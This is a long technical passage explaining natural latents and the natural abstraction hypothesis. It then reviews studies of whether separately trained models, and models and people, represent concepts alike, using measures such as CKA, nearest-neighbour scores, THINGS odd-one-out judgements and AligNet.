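Wentworth and Lorell turn part of the hypothesis into mathematics. Suppose that Alice and Bob each have a statistical model of the same two observations, X₁ and X₂. For a gas in equilibrium, these could be the exact positions and speeds of the molecules in two well-separated regions. Alice explains the observations with a latent variable L, and Bob explains them with a latent variable M. When can Alice be sure that Bob's variable contains hers? The answer involves three conditions:

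- Agreement on observables: Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂.
- Mediation: for someone who knows the latent variable, X₁ is no further help in predicting X₂. For Alice's variable, this means p(X₁, X₂ | L) = p(X₁ | L) p(X₂ | L).
- Redundancy: either observation alone is enough to work out the latent variable, so L = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

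A natural latent is a latent variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy. The temperature of the gas very nearly satisfies both. Measuring it in either region gives the same value, and someone who knows it learns almost nothing about the molecules in one region by studying those in the other.

The first theorem is that any latent that mediates determines any latent that is redundant. Here is the proof for the case where the conditions hold exactly. Suppose M mediates, L is redundant, and M is fixed at one of its values. X₁ and X₂ are then independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But both equal L, so L is independent of itself. This is possible only if L has a single possible value, so L cannot vary once M is fixed. In the gas example, any variables Bob chooses that explain everything the two regions have in common also determine the temperature.

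The second theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree on the observables and that Alice's latent L and Bob's latent M both mediate. Alice can then guarantee that L is a function of M, whatever latent Bob has chosen, if and only if L is natural. The "if" part follows from the first theorem. For the "only if" part, Bob could choose M = X₁, which mediates because once M is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. Alice's guarantee then requires L to be a function of X₁. Bob could also choose M = X₂, so L must be a function of X₂ as well, which is the redundancy condition. The theorem requires Alice's latent to mediate because otherwise L could be a constant, which is a function of any M but explains nothing.

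This guarantees only that Bob's latent determines Alice's, not the reverse. If Bob tracks every molecule, for example, Alice can't express most of what he knows in terms of temperature. If Bob's latent is also natural, each determines the other, so they contain the same information, though possibly in different units, like Celsius and Fahrenheit.

### Does tone beat match?

Suppose a writer produces two articles in the same tone, each about either sport or politics. Let a be the shared tone (1 for cheerful, 0 for gloomy), and let b and c be the topics of the first and second articles (1 for sport, 0 for politics), where a, b and c are independent fair bits. The observations are X₁ = (a, b) and X₂ = (a, c). Then a is a natural latent, because either article is enough to determine it and the two articles are independent given a.

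Bob might instead use the pair (a, b), which also mediates but includes the first article's topic, b, unnecessarily. He could not use b alone, because it does not explain the tone the articles share. By the first theorem, every latent that mediates must determine the tone, a, even if it looks quite different. For example, Bob could describe the first article by its topic and *match*, which is 1 when a = b and 0 otherwise. Neither is the tone, but together they determine it, since the tone equals b if *match* is 1 and the opposite of b if *match* is 0.

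*Match* has no such guarantee. It depends on the topic of the first article, which nobody can work out from the second, so someone who uses X₂ as a latent can't express it. This is a reason to favour tone over match, but it depends on how we divided the data. If X₁ and X₂ were two halves of one article, they would share both topic and tone, and the pair *topic and match* would be just as natural as *topic and tone*.

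Often no exact natural latent exists. Let X₁ be a fair bit and let X₂ be a copy of it that has a 10 per cent chance of being flipped. X₁ = 0 sometimes occurs with X₂ = 0 and sometimes with X₂ = 1, so redundancy requires f₂(0) and f₂(1) both to equal f₁(0). X₁ = 1 also occurs with both values of X₂, so they must both equal f₁(1) too, and L is a constant. But a constant cannot explain why the two bits agree 90 per cent of the time, so mediation fails. In general, an exact natural latent exists only if some quantity is always equal in the two observations and accounts for all the dependence between them.

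### When the conditions hold approximately

Real data are noisy, so the results would be of little use if they required exact equality. Wentworth and Lorell measure errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. The redundancy error is the average uncertainty about L that remains for someone who has seen only one of the observations. The mediation error measures how much X₁ and X₂ still depend on each other when M is known. The uncertainty about L for someone who knows M is then at most

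mediation error + 2 × redundancy error.

In their example, Carol has a coin with an unknown bias and considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times, notes the median (the side that came up more often), and then flips it another 1,000 times. The bias mediates perfectly between the two batches. The median is nearly redundant, because the two batches almost always have the same median unless the coin is close to fair. On average, someone who sees only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median. The theorem therefore guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that median. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits.

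The noisy copy does much worse. If Alice takes X₁ as her latent, someone who sees X₂ still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about X₁. Carol's example works because each observation contains many flips, and a single flip would reveal little about the bias. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping observations this way, for instance treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two sets of 500. If X₁ and X₂ each contained hundreds of noisy readings of the same bit, a majority vote within either would almost always recover the bit.

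### The choice of parts

The results assume that Alice and Bob divide the data into the same parts. Chan, Lang and Jenner show that the choice of parts can change which information is redundant. For example, if two particles on a line are always on the same side of zero, either particle's position reveals the side, so the side is redundant information. But physicists describe such systems both by the particles' positions and, equally well, by their centre of mass and the distance between them. In the second description the side is not redundant, because the distance doesn't reveal it.

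Wentworth replied that physical influences are local, which gives learners a strong reason to divide the world into local patches. No ordinary sense organ mixes the states of five distant places into one reading. How a learner describes each patch internally makes no difference to the results. The reviewers were not persuaded, because describing many particles by their centre of mass is reasonable and involves all of them at once. Locality seems to rule out the strangest divisions, but it doesn't determine whether the patches should be two articles or two halves of one article, and that choice changed whether *match* was part of a natural latent.

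Wentworth accepts that full redundancy is too strict for most everyday abstractions, and the obvious weaker conditions also have problems. Nobody can tell from one atom whether it belongs to a dog or a cat, so *dog* is not redundant across atoms. It may be redundant across larger pieces, such as the face, the fur and the bark, but in a precisely engineered machine, perhaps nobody could tell from any single piece what the whole is doing.

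### The same information in a different form

Even when a natural latent exists, the theorems concern only information, not how a learner stores it. Chan, Lang and Jenner give the extreme case of a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, as in cryptography. If Bob stores Alice's concept scrambled with such a function, his latent contains all the information in hers, but nobody could extract it in practice.

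*Topic and match* show that the problem can arise without cryptography. If Bob stores b and *match* as two numbers, together they determine an article's tone. But each number has the same average for cheerful and gloomy articles, so no linear probe can detect the tone. Wentworth agreed in 2023 that the theory needed to cover how learners represent abstractions and said he was working on it, but the 2025 theorems still don't cover it.

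They also don't prove the discreteness claim. Different patches of a gear share both its speed and its temperature, so the pair (ω, T) is a natural latent across the patches. But (ω + T, ω − T) contains the same information, so it is just as natural. The same ambiguity arises whenever data identify latent variables only up to a linear map. Comparing the gear with a motionless casing at the same temperature would single out T, but again only because we chose different parts to compare.

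Quine's rabbit remains a puzzle for a similar reason. Wherever there is a rabbit there are undetached rabbit parts, and vice versa, so each variable determines the other, and under the theorems they count as one latent. That may be enough to predict where rabbits will go, but Quine was asking about a difference in meaning between terms that carry the same information.

### Would real learners use natural latents?

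Chan, Lang and Jenner noted that none of Wentworth's theorems implied that learners converge on the same abstractions. The later results don't either, because they describe what Bob's latent must contain *if* it mediates. Some networks would meet that condition. Suppose a network reads X₁ and predicts X₂, and all its information passes through one layer. If its predictions are perfect, that layer's activation must contain everything in X₁ that is relevant to X₂. The activation is therefore a mediator, and by the first theorem it determines every redundant latent. For example, a network that perfectly predicted one region of a gas from another would have to contain the temperature in some form.

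Real networks predict imperfectly, but the proofs allow only for errors in mediation and redundancy, not, in general, for small disagreements about the predictions themselves. The argument also doesn't show that the network stores temperature separately or in a readable form, and it doesn't address people. Wentworth and Lorell do argue informally, without a proof, that learners will tend to use natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates, so it should suit a system with limited capacity. It is also the largest redundant variable, so it should suit a system that cannot rely on any single input.

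The essay *Abstractions are not Natural* argues the opposite, that systems share abstractions almost entirely because the systems are similar. It describes a game on a grid of 36 black or white squares, which start in a random pattern. One player scores points for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half. The other scores points for white squares around the rim and black squares in the middle. If both have limited memory, the first will probably learn the concept *top half* and the second *outer rim*, though they see the same world through the same senses.

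In a reply to the essay, Wentworth agreed that learners with different goals should converge, and that a failure to converge would be a standard way to refute the hypothesis. He added that the goals must reward fairly general abilities and the learners must actually acquire them. A learner can avoid natural abstractions by simulating every detail, which takes an enormous amount of computation, or by using abstractions that don't fit the world, which leads to mistakes. In his view, reasoning that is both efficient and correct has to use natural abstractions, though different learners may use different ones from the available set.

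The game is a weak counterexample even without this condition. If the squares start out independent, no square carries information about another, so the only natural latent is a constant and the theory doesn't predict any shared concepts. Another reader of the essay pointed out that if both players used the same board, each would need the other's concepts to predict what the other would do. Still, Wentworth's condition makes the hypothesis harder to test, because one can always say that learners that failed to converge were not general enough. It also means the hypothesis predicts little about narrow models, such as an image classifier trained on a few categories.

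A further objection is that what counts as a good summary depends on the observer. Pressure and temperature are useful to observers who cannot see molecules, but they might seem useless to someone who wanted to know the exact position of one particle. Wentworth answers that, because of chaos, ordinary measurements of a gas predict a particle's later position no better than pressure, volume and temperature do. He concedes that an observer with much finer senses could have different natural abstractions. But he expects capable learners to overcome the limits of their senses, as people did when they built instruments for infrared light and radio waves and found both concepts useful.

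This answer is reasonable for learners that can build instruments. A network trained on a fixed set of photographs can't, so its concepts depend on what the cameras recorded and which pictures people chose to keep. The answer also weakens the hypothesis, which then predicts only that models will use concepts people can learn, including ones they don't yet have.

Wentworth has always described the hypothesis as mainly an empirical claim. Chan, Lang and Jenner were worried that nobody had run a major experiment based on the theory nearly two years after he announced his plan to test it. Wentworth replied that he had made some simple checks on small networks that recognise handwritten digits, and wanted to get the theory right before trying to convince others. The reviewers thought that researchers who study trained networks directly were already making more progress on whether different learners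 share concepts. That research has since led to the Platonic representation hypothesis, which predicts that models will represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they improve.

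## Do separately trained models represent things alike?

Researchers test the Platonic representation hypothesis by giving two models the same items and comparing which items each model represents as similar. Comparing activations number by number doesn't work, because the fiftieth neuron in one network doesn't correspond to the fiftieth in another, and one layer may have 768 neurons and the other 4,096. Even the activations of two copies of the same model can differ by a rotation.

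### Comparing models without shared coordinates

A kernel is a table of similarities between items. If f(xᵢ) is a model's activation for item i, the entry in row i and column j is the dot product

K(i, j) = f(xᵢ) · f(xⱼ).

With 100 items, the table has 100 rows and 100 columns however many neurons the model has, and rotating all the activations together doesn't change it. Researchers can compare an image model with a language model by using captioned pictures, where item i is a picture for the image model and its caption for the language model.

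Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two complete tables, K and L. It first subtracts each model's average activation from all its activations, which gives the centred tables K̄ and L̄, and then computes

CKA = Σ K̄(i, j) L̄(i, j) / √(Σ K̄(i, j)² × Σ L̄(i, j)²), summing over all i and j.

The result is 1 if one centred table is a multiple of the other, and lower the less their patterns match.

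Mutual nearest neighbours is a less demanding measure. For each item, it lists the k most similar items according to each model, and the score is the average share of items that the two lists have in common. For example, suppose an image model puts dogs closest to wolves, because they look alike, while a language model puts dogs closest to cats, because people write about both as pets. If k is 1, the two lists for dogs have nothing in common, so dogs contribute zero to the average.

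| Item | Image model | Language model | Two nearest (image) | Two nearest (language) | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | 6 | dog, wolf | dog, car | 1 |
| Dog | 2 | 5 | wolf, cat | cat, car | 1 |
| Wolf | 3 | 0 | dog, cat | dog, cat | 2 |
| Car | 10 | 9 | bus, wolf | bus, cat | 1 |
| Bus | 15 | 10 | car, wolf | car, cat | 1 |

The lists share 6 of 10 entries, so the score is 0.6. This is weak evidence of agreement, because random lists of k neighbours among n items would score k/(n − 1) on average, which is 2/4 here. With one number per item, CKA is the squared correlation between the two columns of positions, 70²/(158 × 62) = 0.50. CKA depends on the distances between items, such as dogs and wolves being 1 apart in the image model and 5 apart in the language model, while the neighbour score depends only on which items are closest.

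### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things, and the paper compares pictures and texts to those shadows.

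Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on many tasks had similar representations, while the weak ones varied more. They also compared language models with vision models on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, using the ten nearest neighbours of each item. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more it tended to agree with the vision models. The highest score was 0.16, where chance would give about 0.01 and the maximum is 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 indicates strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement with major differences still to explain.

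In model stitching experiments, researchers connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a simple trained layer. If the combined network works well, the later layers can use the other network's activations, which a similarity score alone does not show. Stitching has worked between vision models trained on different sets of pictures, and even between a vision model and a language model.

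Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence:

- Fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few, so models that do more have less room to differ.
- If a best representation exists, larger models are more likely to come close to it.
- Networks favour simple solutions, and larger networks may do so more strongly.

The first reason rules out some options but leaves more than one. An article's topic and *match* contain the same information as its topic and tone, so any task that can be done with one pair can be done with the other. The second reason assumes that there is a single best representation. The choice between tone and *match* therefore depends on which is simpler, and what is simple for a network need not be simple for a person.

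Huh and colleagues also prove convergence for an idealised world. They consider networks that learn to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time. At best, such a network makes the similarity of a and b equal, up to a constant, to

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))],

where P(a, b) is the probability that both occur close together. If thunder follows lightning 50 times as often as it would by chance, their similarity is log 50. This is the same for films and for written reports, provided that every event has exactly one picture and one description, and each of these belongs to only one event. Real captions leave things out, and no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". In a preliminary test, more detailed captions did increase the agreement between language and vision models, as one would expect if missing information explained part of the gap.

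### Scores that rise by chance

Better models also tend to be wider and deeper, and *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that width and depth can each raise similarity scores without any real agreement between the models' representations.

Width mainly affects global measures such as CKA. The dot product of two random vectors with many entries is small compared with each vector's dot product with itself. A very wide model's similarity table therefore has large numbers on its diagonal and small ones elsewhere, so two such tables look alike even if the models have nothing in common. The CKA expected by chance grows roughly with the ratio of neurons to items. Some models that Huh and colleagues compared had eight times as many neurons in a layer as there were pictures. In simulations with random numbers, uncorrected CKA came close to 0.8. The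 chance level of the neighbour score does not depend on width.

Depth matters because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two models with 30 layers each offer 900 chances to find a lucky match, and two with 60 layers offer 3,600. Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems as follows:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest, T.
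2. Shuffle the captions so that each picture gets a random one, using the same shuffle for all layers. Search for the highest score again, and repeat this 200 to 500 times with new shuffles.
3. Sort T together with the shuffled scores, and take the value 95 per cent of the way up as the threshold τ.
4. Report (T − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if T is below τ.

If T is 0.8 and τ is 0.6, the calibrated score is (0.8 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 0.5. Because the shuffled data go through the same search for the best layers, the threshold includes the advantage that deeper models get from the search.

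The researchers applied this to 204 pairs of language and vision models and measured how strongly each score correlated with the language model's capability.

| Measure | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a built-in correction for small samples | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

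After calibration, all 204 model pairs still agreed more than chance on both global and local measures, but most of the evidence that global agreement grows as language models improve disappeared. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an Aristotelian hypothesis that models converge on which items are neighbours. They found no such convergence on how far apart the neighbours are.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once, since the neighbour score is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on the size of each similarity. The paper adds a global measure that ignores distances. It counts the links shared by the two models' minimum spanning trees, where a minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the items. In the five-item example, both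 trees link cat to dog, dog to wolf and car to bus. The fourth link, which connects the animals to the vehicles, joins wolf to car in the image model's tree and cat to car in the language model's, so the trees share three links out of four.

After calibration, this score also generally rose with capability. When the models also had to agree on the lengths of the shared links, with a 10 per cent disagreement removing about 60 per cent of a link's weight, the tree score fell to 35 per cent of its original value and the neighbour score to 39 per cent. So the models agree much more on which items belong together than on how far apart they are. The evidence for global agreement is weaker than it looks, because a minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its single nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. This may partly explain why You and colleagues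 found a correlation of 0.97 between the tree and neighbour scores.

### How fine is the agreement?

In a collection of 1,024 items, the ten nearest neighbours are the nearest 1 per cent. If the collection contains only a few cars, a car may have the same neighbours in both models because nothing else is closer. In a collection of millions, the nearest item can be a car photographed from the same angle in the image model and a caption about the same make of car in the language model, so the neighbours differ even though both are reasonable.

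Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Back into Plato's Cave* by enlarging the collection. For one vision model and one language model, going from 1,024 items to 15 million lowered the score from 0.135 to 0.008 with ten neighbours, and from 0.058 to 0.001 with only the nearest neighbour. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept much higher scores, between 0.35 and 0.62, in the larger collections, so a larger collection doesn't by itself push the score close to zero. Even 0.008 is far above chance, but identical representations would agree at every level of detail.

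When the researchers kept the number of neighbours at 1 per cent of the collection, the score between vision and language models stayed stable as the collection grew. They conclude that the original experiment measured agreement on broad categories. The same applies to the "local" agreement that Gröger and colleagues still found after calibration, because they also used 1,024 items and at least ten neighbours.

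Poor captions are only part of the explanation. Koepke and colleagues had a language model write descriptions of about 500 words for a million pictures. These descriptions raised the scores, but the scores still fell as the collection grew. In a separate test, the researchers checked whether models ranked all pairs of pictures in the same order of similarity. Agreement between vision and language models was only 51 to 58 per cent of that between vision models, and lengthening captions beyond 100 to 250 words barely raised it. Within single categories the figure was 77 to 85 per cent, which seems at odds with the idea that models agree on broad categories and differ mainly in the details.

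Koepke and colleagues also checked whether the trend continued in newer language models, using 55 models in all. It did not when they measured capability with four tests of reasoning and knowledge. On those tests, the line fitted to the original models predicted the newer models' agreement with vision models less accurately than guessing the newer models' average for each one. The trend partly continued when they measured capability by text prediction or common-sense sentence completion. They kept the vision models fixed, so better ones might still raise agreement, though it levelled off with all four sizes of the vision model they tried.

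### Models of molecules and materials

Vision and language models learn from pictures and texts that people made. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models, many of them trained instead on simulated atoms or protein structures. Some take a molecule as a string of letters, and others take the positions of its atoms. The representations of these two kinds of model matched more closely on small molecules than those of language and vision models had on captioned pictures, by a related neighbour measure.

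On materials like those most of the models were trained on, models that predicted energy more accurately had representations more similar to the best model's, and weak models' representations tended to differ from one another. Training data affected similarity more than architecture did. For example, one eSEN model's representations were more similar to those of a different architecture trained on the same dataset than to those of another eSEN model trained on different data.

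On large molecules unlike most of the training data, nearly all the models performed poorly, yet their representations contained almost the same information. Representations were now most alike among models that shared an architecture, rather than among those that shared training data. Compared with familiar materials, the representations matched less closely on which molecules were near neighbours but more closely in their global structure. Edamadaka and colleagues interpret this as a collapse in which the models lose the information needed to represent complex molecules.

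Two models can agree even if both capture little about their subject. If they represented only the number of atoms in a molecule, they would agree perfectly about which molecules are similar but would capture very little chemistry. A high agreement score is more informative if the models also make accurate predictions on the same items.

### Matching individual features

*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) looks for individual dimensions that recur across 162 vision models, because a score for a whole representation does not show which concepts two models share. The recurring dimensions appeared across architectures, training objectives and datasets, and they captured high-level properties of objects. They are more direct evidence of shared concepts than a neighbour score, since two models could have the same neighbours while relying on different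 properties.

To compare two language models, researchers can run the same text through both and pair up the sparse autoencoder features that are active on the same words. But a low match would be hard to interpret, because even two dictionaries (sets of features) trained on the same model can differ considerably. Comparing two dictionaries from one model would show how much of the mismatch comes from the method. *SharedSAE* (2026) aims to build a single dictionary for several language models. This avoids matching features afterwards, but finding a feature in the shared dictionary doesn't prove that each model uses it.

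### A shared world or shared data?

The main alternative to the Platonic explanation is that models agree because they learn from the same human-made data. Language models train on overlapping collections of web pages, and image models mostly on photographs that people chose to take and keep. People also chose the Wikipedia pictures used to test the models, and wrote the captions. Koepke and colleagues consider agreement on broad categories unsurprising given how much internet data overlap. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often try to build systems that resemble people, and so may produce similar models even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

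The scientific models help separate the influence of shared data from that of human descriptions. Many of them learned from simulated forces and energies, so human descriptions can't explain why they agree. But the strong effect of the training dataset suggests that shared data explain a good deal of the agreement, and people still chose which materials to simulate. The recurring dimensions in vision models do not depend on any one dataset, but they could still reflect habits common to photographers everywhere, such as centring a single object in the frame. A better test would use pictures taken by cameras at random places and times, with no one selecting the results.

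The two explanations can both be partly right. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, people's categories reflect the structure of the world, and human-made data would pass that structure on to models. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that there is no consensus on what the representations are converging to. This makes it hard to say what evidence would favour one explanation over the other.

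### From agreement between models to agreement with people

Two models can agree closely without using human concepts. For example, two clothing classifiers would get a perfect agreement score if they both sorted pictures by the same pattern in the weave of knitwear, even if it were one that people have no name for.

Similarity scores can nevertheless distinguish some concepts that predictions can't. Suppose one model stores an article's topic and tone as two numbers, each 1 or −1, and another stores its topic and *match*. Over the four kinds of article, the CKA between them is 0.5, although they contain the same information. But two models that both store *match* score 1, as do two that both store tone, so we can't tell from the score which pair uses the human concept. A model that stores "topic plus tone" and "topic minus tone" also scores 1 against one that stores topic and tone separately,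 because the two representations differ only by rotation and scale. So even if the CKA between a model and a person were 1, the model might not have a separate direction for tone.

We can also compare models with people, because a table of how similar people find various items is a kernel too. Among the 162 vision models, those with more of the recurring dimensions better predicted which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out (a correlation of 0.76). This suggests that what vision models have in common is related to what they share with people, at least for pictures of objects.

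## Do models group things as people do?

Researchers often use the odd-one-out task to compare a model's groupings with people's. A person looks at three pictures and picks the one least like the other two. Someone who sees a cat, a dog and a candelabra and picks the candelabra presumably finds the cat and the dog the most similar pair. The task needs no category names, and no rating scale that people might use differently.

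The largest set of such judgements comes from THINGS, a database of photographs of 1,854 objects. Hebart and colleagues collected 4.7 million judgements from 12,340 people. Every object has a concrete English noun as its name, so the data can show whether a model groups familiar things as people do, but they won't reveal groupings that nobody has named.

People often disagree about which of three objects is the odd one out. There is no obvious choice among a knife, a table and a candelabra, for example. Hebart and colleagues therefore collected 25 answers to each of 1,000 triplets, and used them to estimate that even a perfect model could predict an individual's answer only about 67 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing.

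### From activations to answers

Most vision models have no built-in way to take this test, so researchers work out an answer from the activations. Suppose a model's activations are (1, 0) for a dog, (0, 1) for a canoe and (0.6, 0.8) for a horse-drawn cart, where the first entry tracks animals and the second tracks vehicles. The researcher computes the similarity S of each pair as a dot product. The most similar pair stays together, and the remaining picture is the odd one out. To get probabilities as well, the researcher applies a softmax:

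p(dog is odd) = exp(S(canoe, cart)) / [exp(S(canoe, cart)) + exp(S(dog, cart)) + exp(S(dog, canoe))].

| Pair | Similarity | Odd one out | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canoe and cart | 0.8 | dog | 44% |
| Dog and cart | 0.6 | canoe | 36% |
| Dog and canoe | 0 | cart | 20% |

The model's answer is therefore the dog. Its odd-one-out accuracy is the share of triplets where its answer matches the human one. Because the researcher chooses the rule, the score describes how the activations are arranged but doesn't show whether the model uses that arrangement to make predictions.

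### Similarity depends on context

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in 1972 that similarity depends on which respects are compared, since any two objects are alike in some and different in others. The psychologist Amos Tversky objected in 1977 to treating similarity as a distance between points. Distances are the same in both directions, but people's similarity judgements sometimes aren't. For example, people more readily say that a portrait resembles its sitter than the reverse. Their judgements also change with context. Robert Nosofsky replied in 1986 that distances can predict human judgements very well if the weight of each dimension can change with context.

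Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, made vision models' similarity judgments depend on context. They used data from people who saw a central picture, which served as the context, surrounded by eight others and chose the two most similar to it. In their model, a small network used the context picture to set weights for different directions in activation space. In one example, the context was a deer and the pictures to compare were a dog, a horse-drawn cart and a canoe. Both people and the new model grouped the dog with the cart and left out the canoe, while a version of the model without context left out the dog.

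The made-up vectors above show how this can happen. Suppose the deer doubles the weight of the animal entry and halves the weight of the vehicle entry. The similarity between the dog and the cart rises from 0.6 to 1.2, and the similarity between the canoe and the cart falls from 0.8 to 0.4, so the canoe becomes the odd one out. Across the dataset, adding context improved accuracy by up to 15 per cent. It helped even in models that researchers had already retrained to match human judgements, so no fixed arrangement of the pictures seems to capture how people group them. A model's THINGS score is best read as its agreement with people averaged over many contexts, since each third picture provides a little context for the other two.

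### Which models agree with people?

*Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) compared many vision models with the THINGS judgements. Models' accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image classification, had almost no correlation with their agreement with people (0.10), and their number of weights did not predict agreement either. Agreement varied substantially with the training objective but little with the architecture when each was varied separately. Models trained on captioned pictures, or on very large and varied collections, agreed with people best.

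Agreement also varied by concept. The models captured people's groupings of food and animals well, but often did poorly on sports equipment and objects associated with royalty. To see how much of the human arrangement could be recovered from the models, the researchers fitted a linear transformation of each model's activations to the human answers and tested it on new objects. The best models then reached 60 to 61.5 per cent agreement. Those trained on 400 million images did about as well as those trained on 6.6 billion, so the researchers doubted that more data alone would close the gap.

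Later work has complicated the result on size. *Neural Networks Reveal a Cognitive Continuum Toward Human Abstraction* (2025) compared over 200 networks with macaques, US children and adults, and adults of the Tsimane, an Indigenous people of Bolivia. The tasks involved matching pictures by meaning, by the regularity of shapes or by the relations between things. The networks' choices, like the macaques', diverged more from those of human adults as the tasks became more abstract. Larger networks sometimes did better on shapes and relations, but size could make them agree less with people when matching by meaning.

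Language may explain part of the difference. *Visual Categorization*, a commentary on a 2026 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, reports that monkeys' choices were closest to those of networks trained only on images, while people's were closest to those of networks trained to match images with text. This fits the advantage of captioned data, though such networks are often also trained on more varied pictures.

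### When the best-fitting model is the wrong one

Fitting a linear transformation makes it harder to tell which model was human-like to begin with. If activations have 1,000 entries, the transformation has a million adjustable numbers, and with that much freedom quite different models can come to predict the same answers. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, measured how serious the problem is with a simulation in which they knew the right answer:

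1. They fitted 20 vision models to the THINGS judgements and adjusted the randomness of each model's answers to match the variation among people.
2. They picked one model and used it to generate artificial judgements.
3. They fitted all 20 original models to these judgements from scratch and checked which one best predicted new answers.

The model that generated the judgements should have ranked first, but it did so less than 80 per cent of the time, even with millions of judgements. The errors systematically favoured some models over others. One cause was that the fitting changed how the models arranged the pictures.

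Fitted comparisons still have some value, since they pick the right model out of 20 nearly 80 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent by chance. But a gap of a point or so between two fitted models is weak evidence about which is more human-like. In the 2022 study, the effect of the training objective is a safer finding than the advantage of large, varied datasets, because it appeared without any fitting, while the dataset advantage was consistent only after fitting. Researchers can avoid the problem by not fitting, but they may then miss human distinctions that a model encodes but gives little weight.

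### The same choice for different reasons

A single score also doesn't show which properties a model and a person have in common. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) treated the image classifier VGG-16 as another participant. They computed its answers to 20 million triplets and looked for a small set of dimensions that could predict those answers. They did the same with people's answers, and found 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people.

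Raters who didn't know which dimensions came from people and which from the network judged most of the human dimensions to be about meaning, such as whether something is food. They judged the network's dimensions to be more often about appearance, such as being round, green or stringy, or about both meaning and appearance. CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures, showed the same visual bias to a lesser degree. Despite this bias, the network's table of similarities correlated at 0.55 with the human one.

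The closest matches were also imperfect. Both people and the network had a dimension that could reasonably be labelled *animal*, but some animals scored low on the network's dimension, while cages and mesh scored high. Heat maps and artificially generated pictures had suggested that the labels of the network's dimensions were right. Mahner and colleagues found the mismatch only when they looked for pictures that scored high for people and low for the network, or the reverse.

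The researchers then removed one dimension at a time to find which mattered most for each choice. The network and people often chose the same odd one out for different reasons. For example, a person might group a lime with a cucumber because both are food, while a network might group them because both are green. Replacing the cucumber with a green ball would distinguish between these reasons.

The dimensions that recur across many models are closer to human ones. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* asked people to label dimensions from 162 models. They could not identify a meaning or visual property for 78 per cent of the dimensions most specific to one model, compared with 4 per cent of the most widely shared ones. About 80 per cent of the widely shared dimensions were at least partly about meaning. The more widely shared half of each model's dimensions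 correctly predicted human odd-one-out choices 42 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for the other half.

The idiosyncratic dimensions contributed just as much to how similar pictures were in a model's representations. A model can therefore have many human-like dimensions and still group pictures differently from people. No single choice of architecture, objective or training data explained which models had more of the shared dimensions, but some of these comparisons involved only nine or ten models and could easily have missed a real effect.

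### AligNet and the missing hierarchy

People group things at several levels at once, so a pug is a dog, an animal and a living thing. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) found that vision models capture relations between similar things, such as breeds of dog, better than broad ones, such as dogs and fish both being animals. One model placed lizards near some plants and fruits because their images had similar colours, textures or backgrounds.

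The researchers' method, AligNet, adds the missing levels in three steps:

1. *Fit a teacher.* They took a large model trained on captioned pictures and fitted a linear transformation, x′ = Wx + b, to the THINGS judgements. The teacher learned the estimated probability of each human answer, so that it would be uncertain about the same triplets as people. A penalty discouraged W from changing which pictures were close neighbours.
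2. *Generate judgements.* They sorted the ImageNet pictures into 500 clusters using the teacher's activations, then drew ten million triplets with two pictures from one cluster and one from another. The teacher supplied a probability for each possible answer.
3. *Retrain other models.* They adjusted the weights of several existing vision models, the students, to reproduce the teacher's probabilities, with a penalty for moving far from the original weights.

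If p is the teacher's probability for an answer and q is the student's, the loss for one triplet is

L = Σ p log(p/q), summing over the three possible answers.

For example, if the teacher's probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the student's are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the loss is about 0.18. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities match.

The teacher reached 61.7 per cent accuracy on THINGS, close to the limit of about 67 per cent. Since the teacher needed only a linear transformation, the original model must already have encoded much of what people rely on, though not as prominently. The students' accuracy on THINGS rose by 21 to 74 per cent relative to their starting points.

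To test the levels separately, the researchers collected new judgements, called Levels, from 473 people. The table gives the range of accuracies across models, in per cent, and how often one person agreed with the majority of the others.

| Type of triplet | Before | After | One person against the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse: three broadly different things | 36.1–57.4 | 65.7–68.6 | 61.9 |
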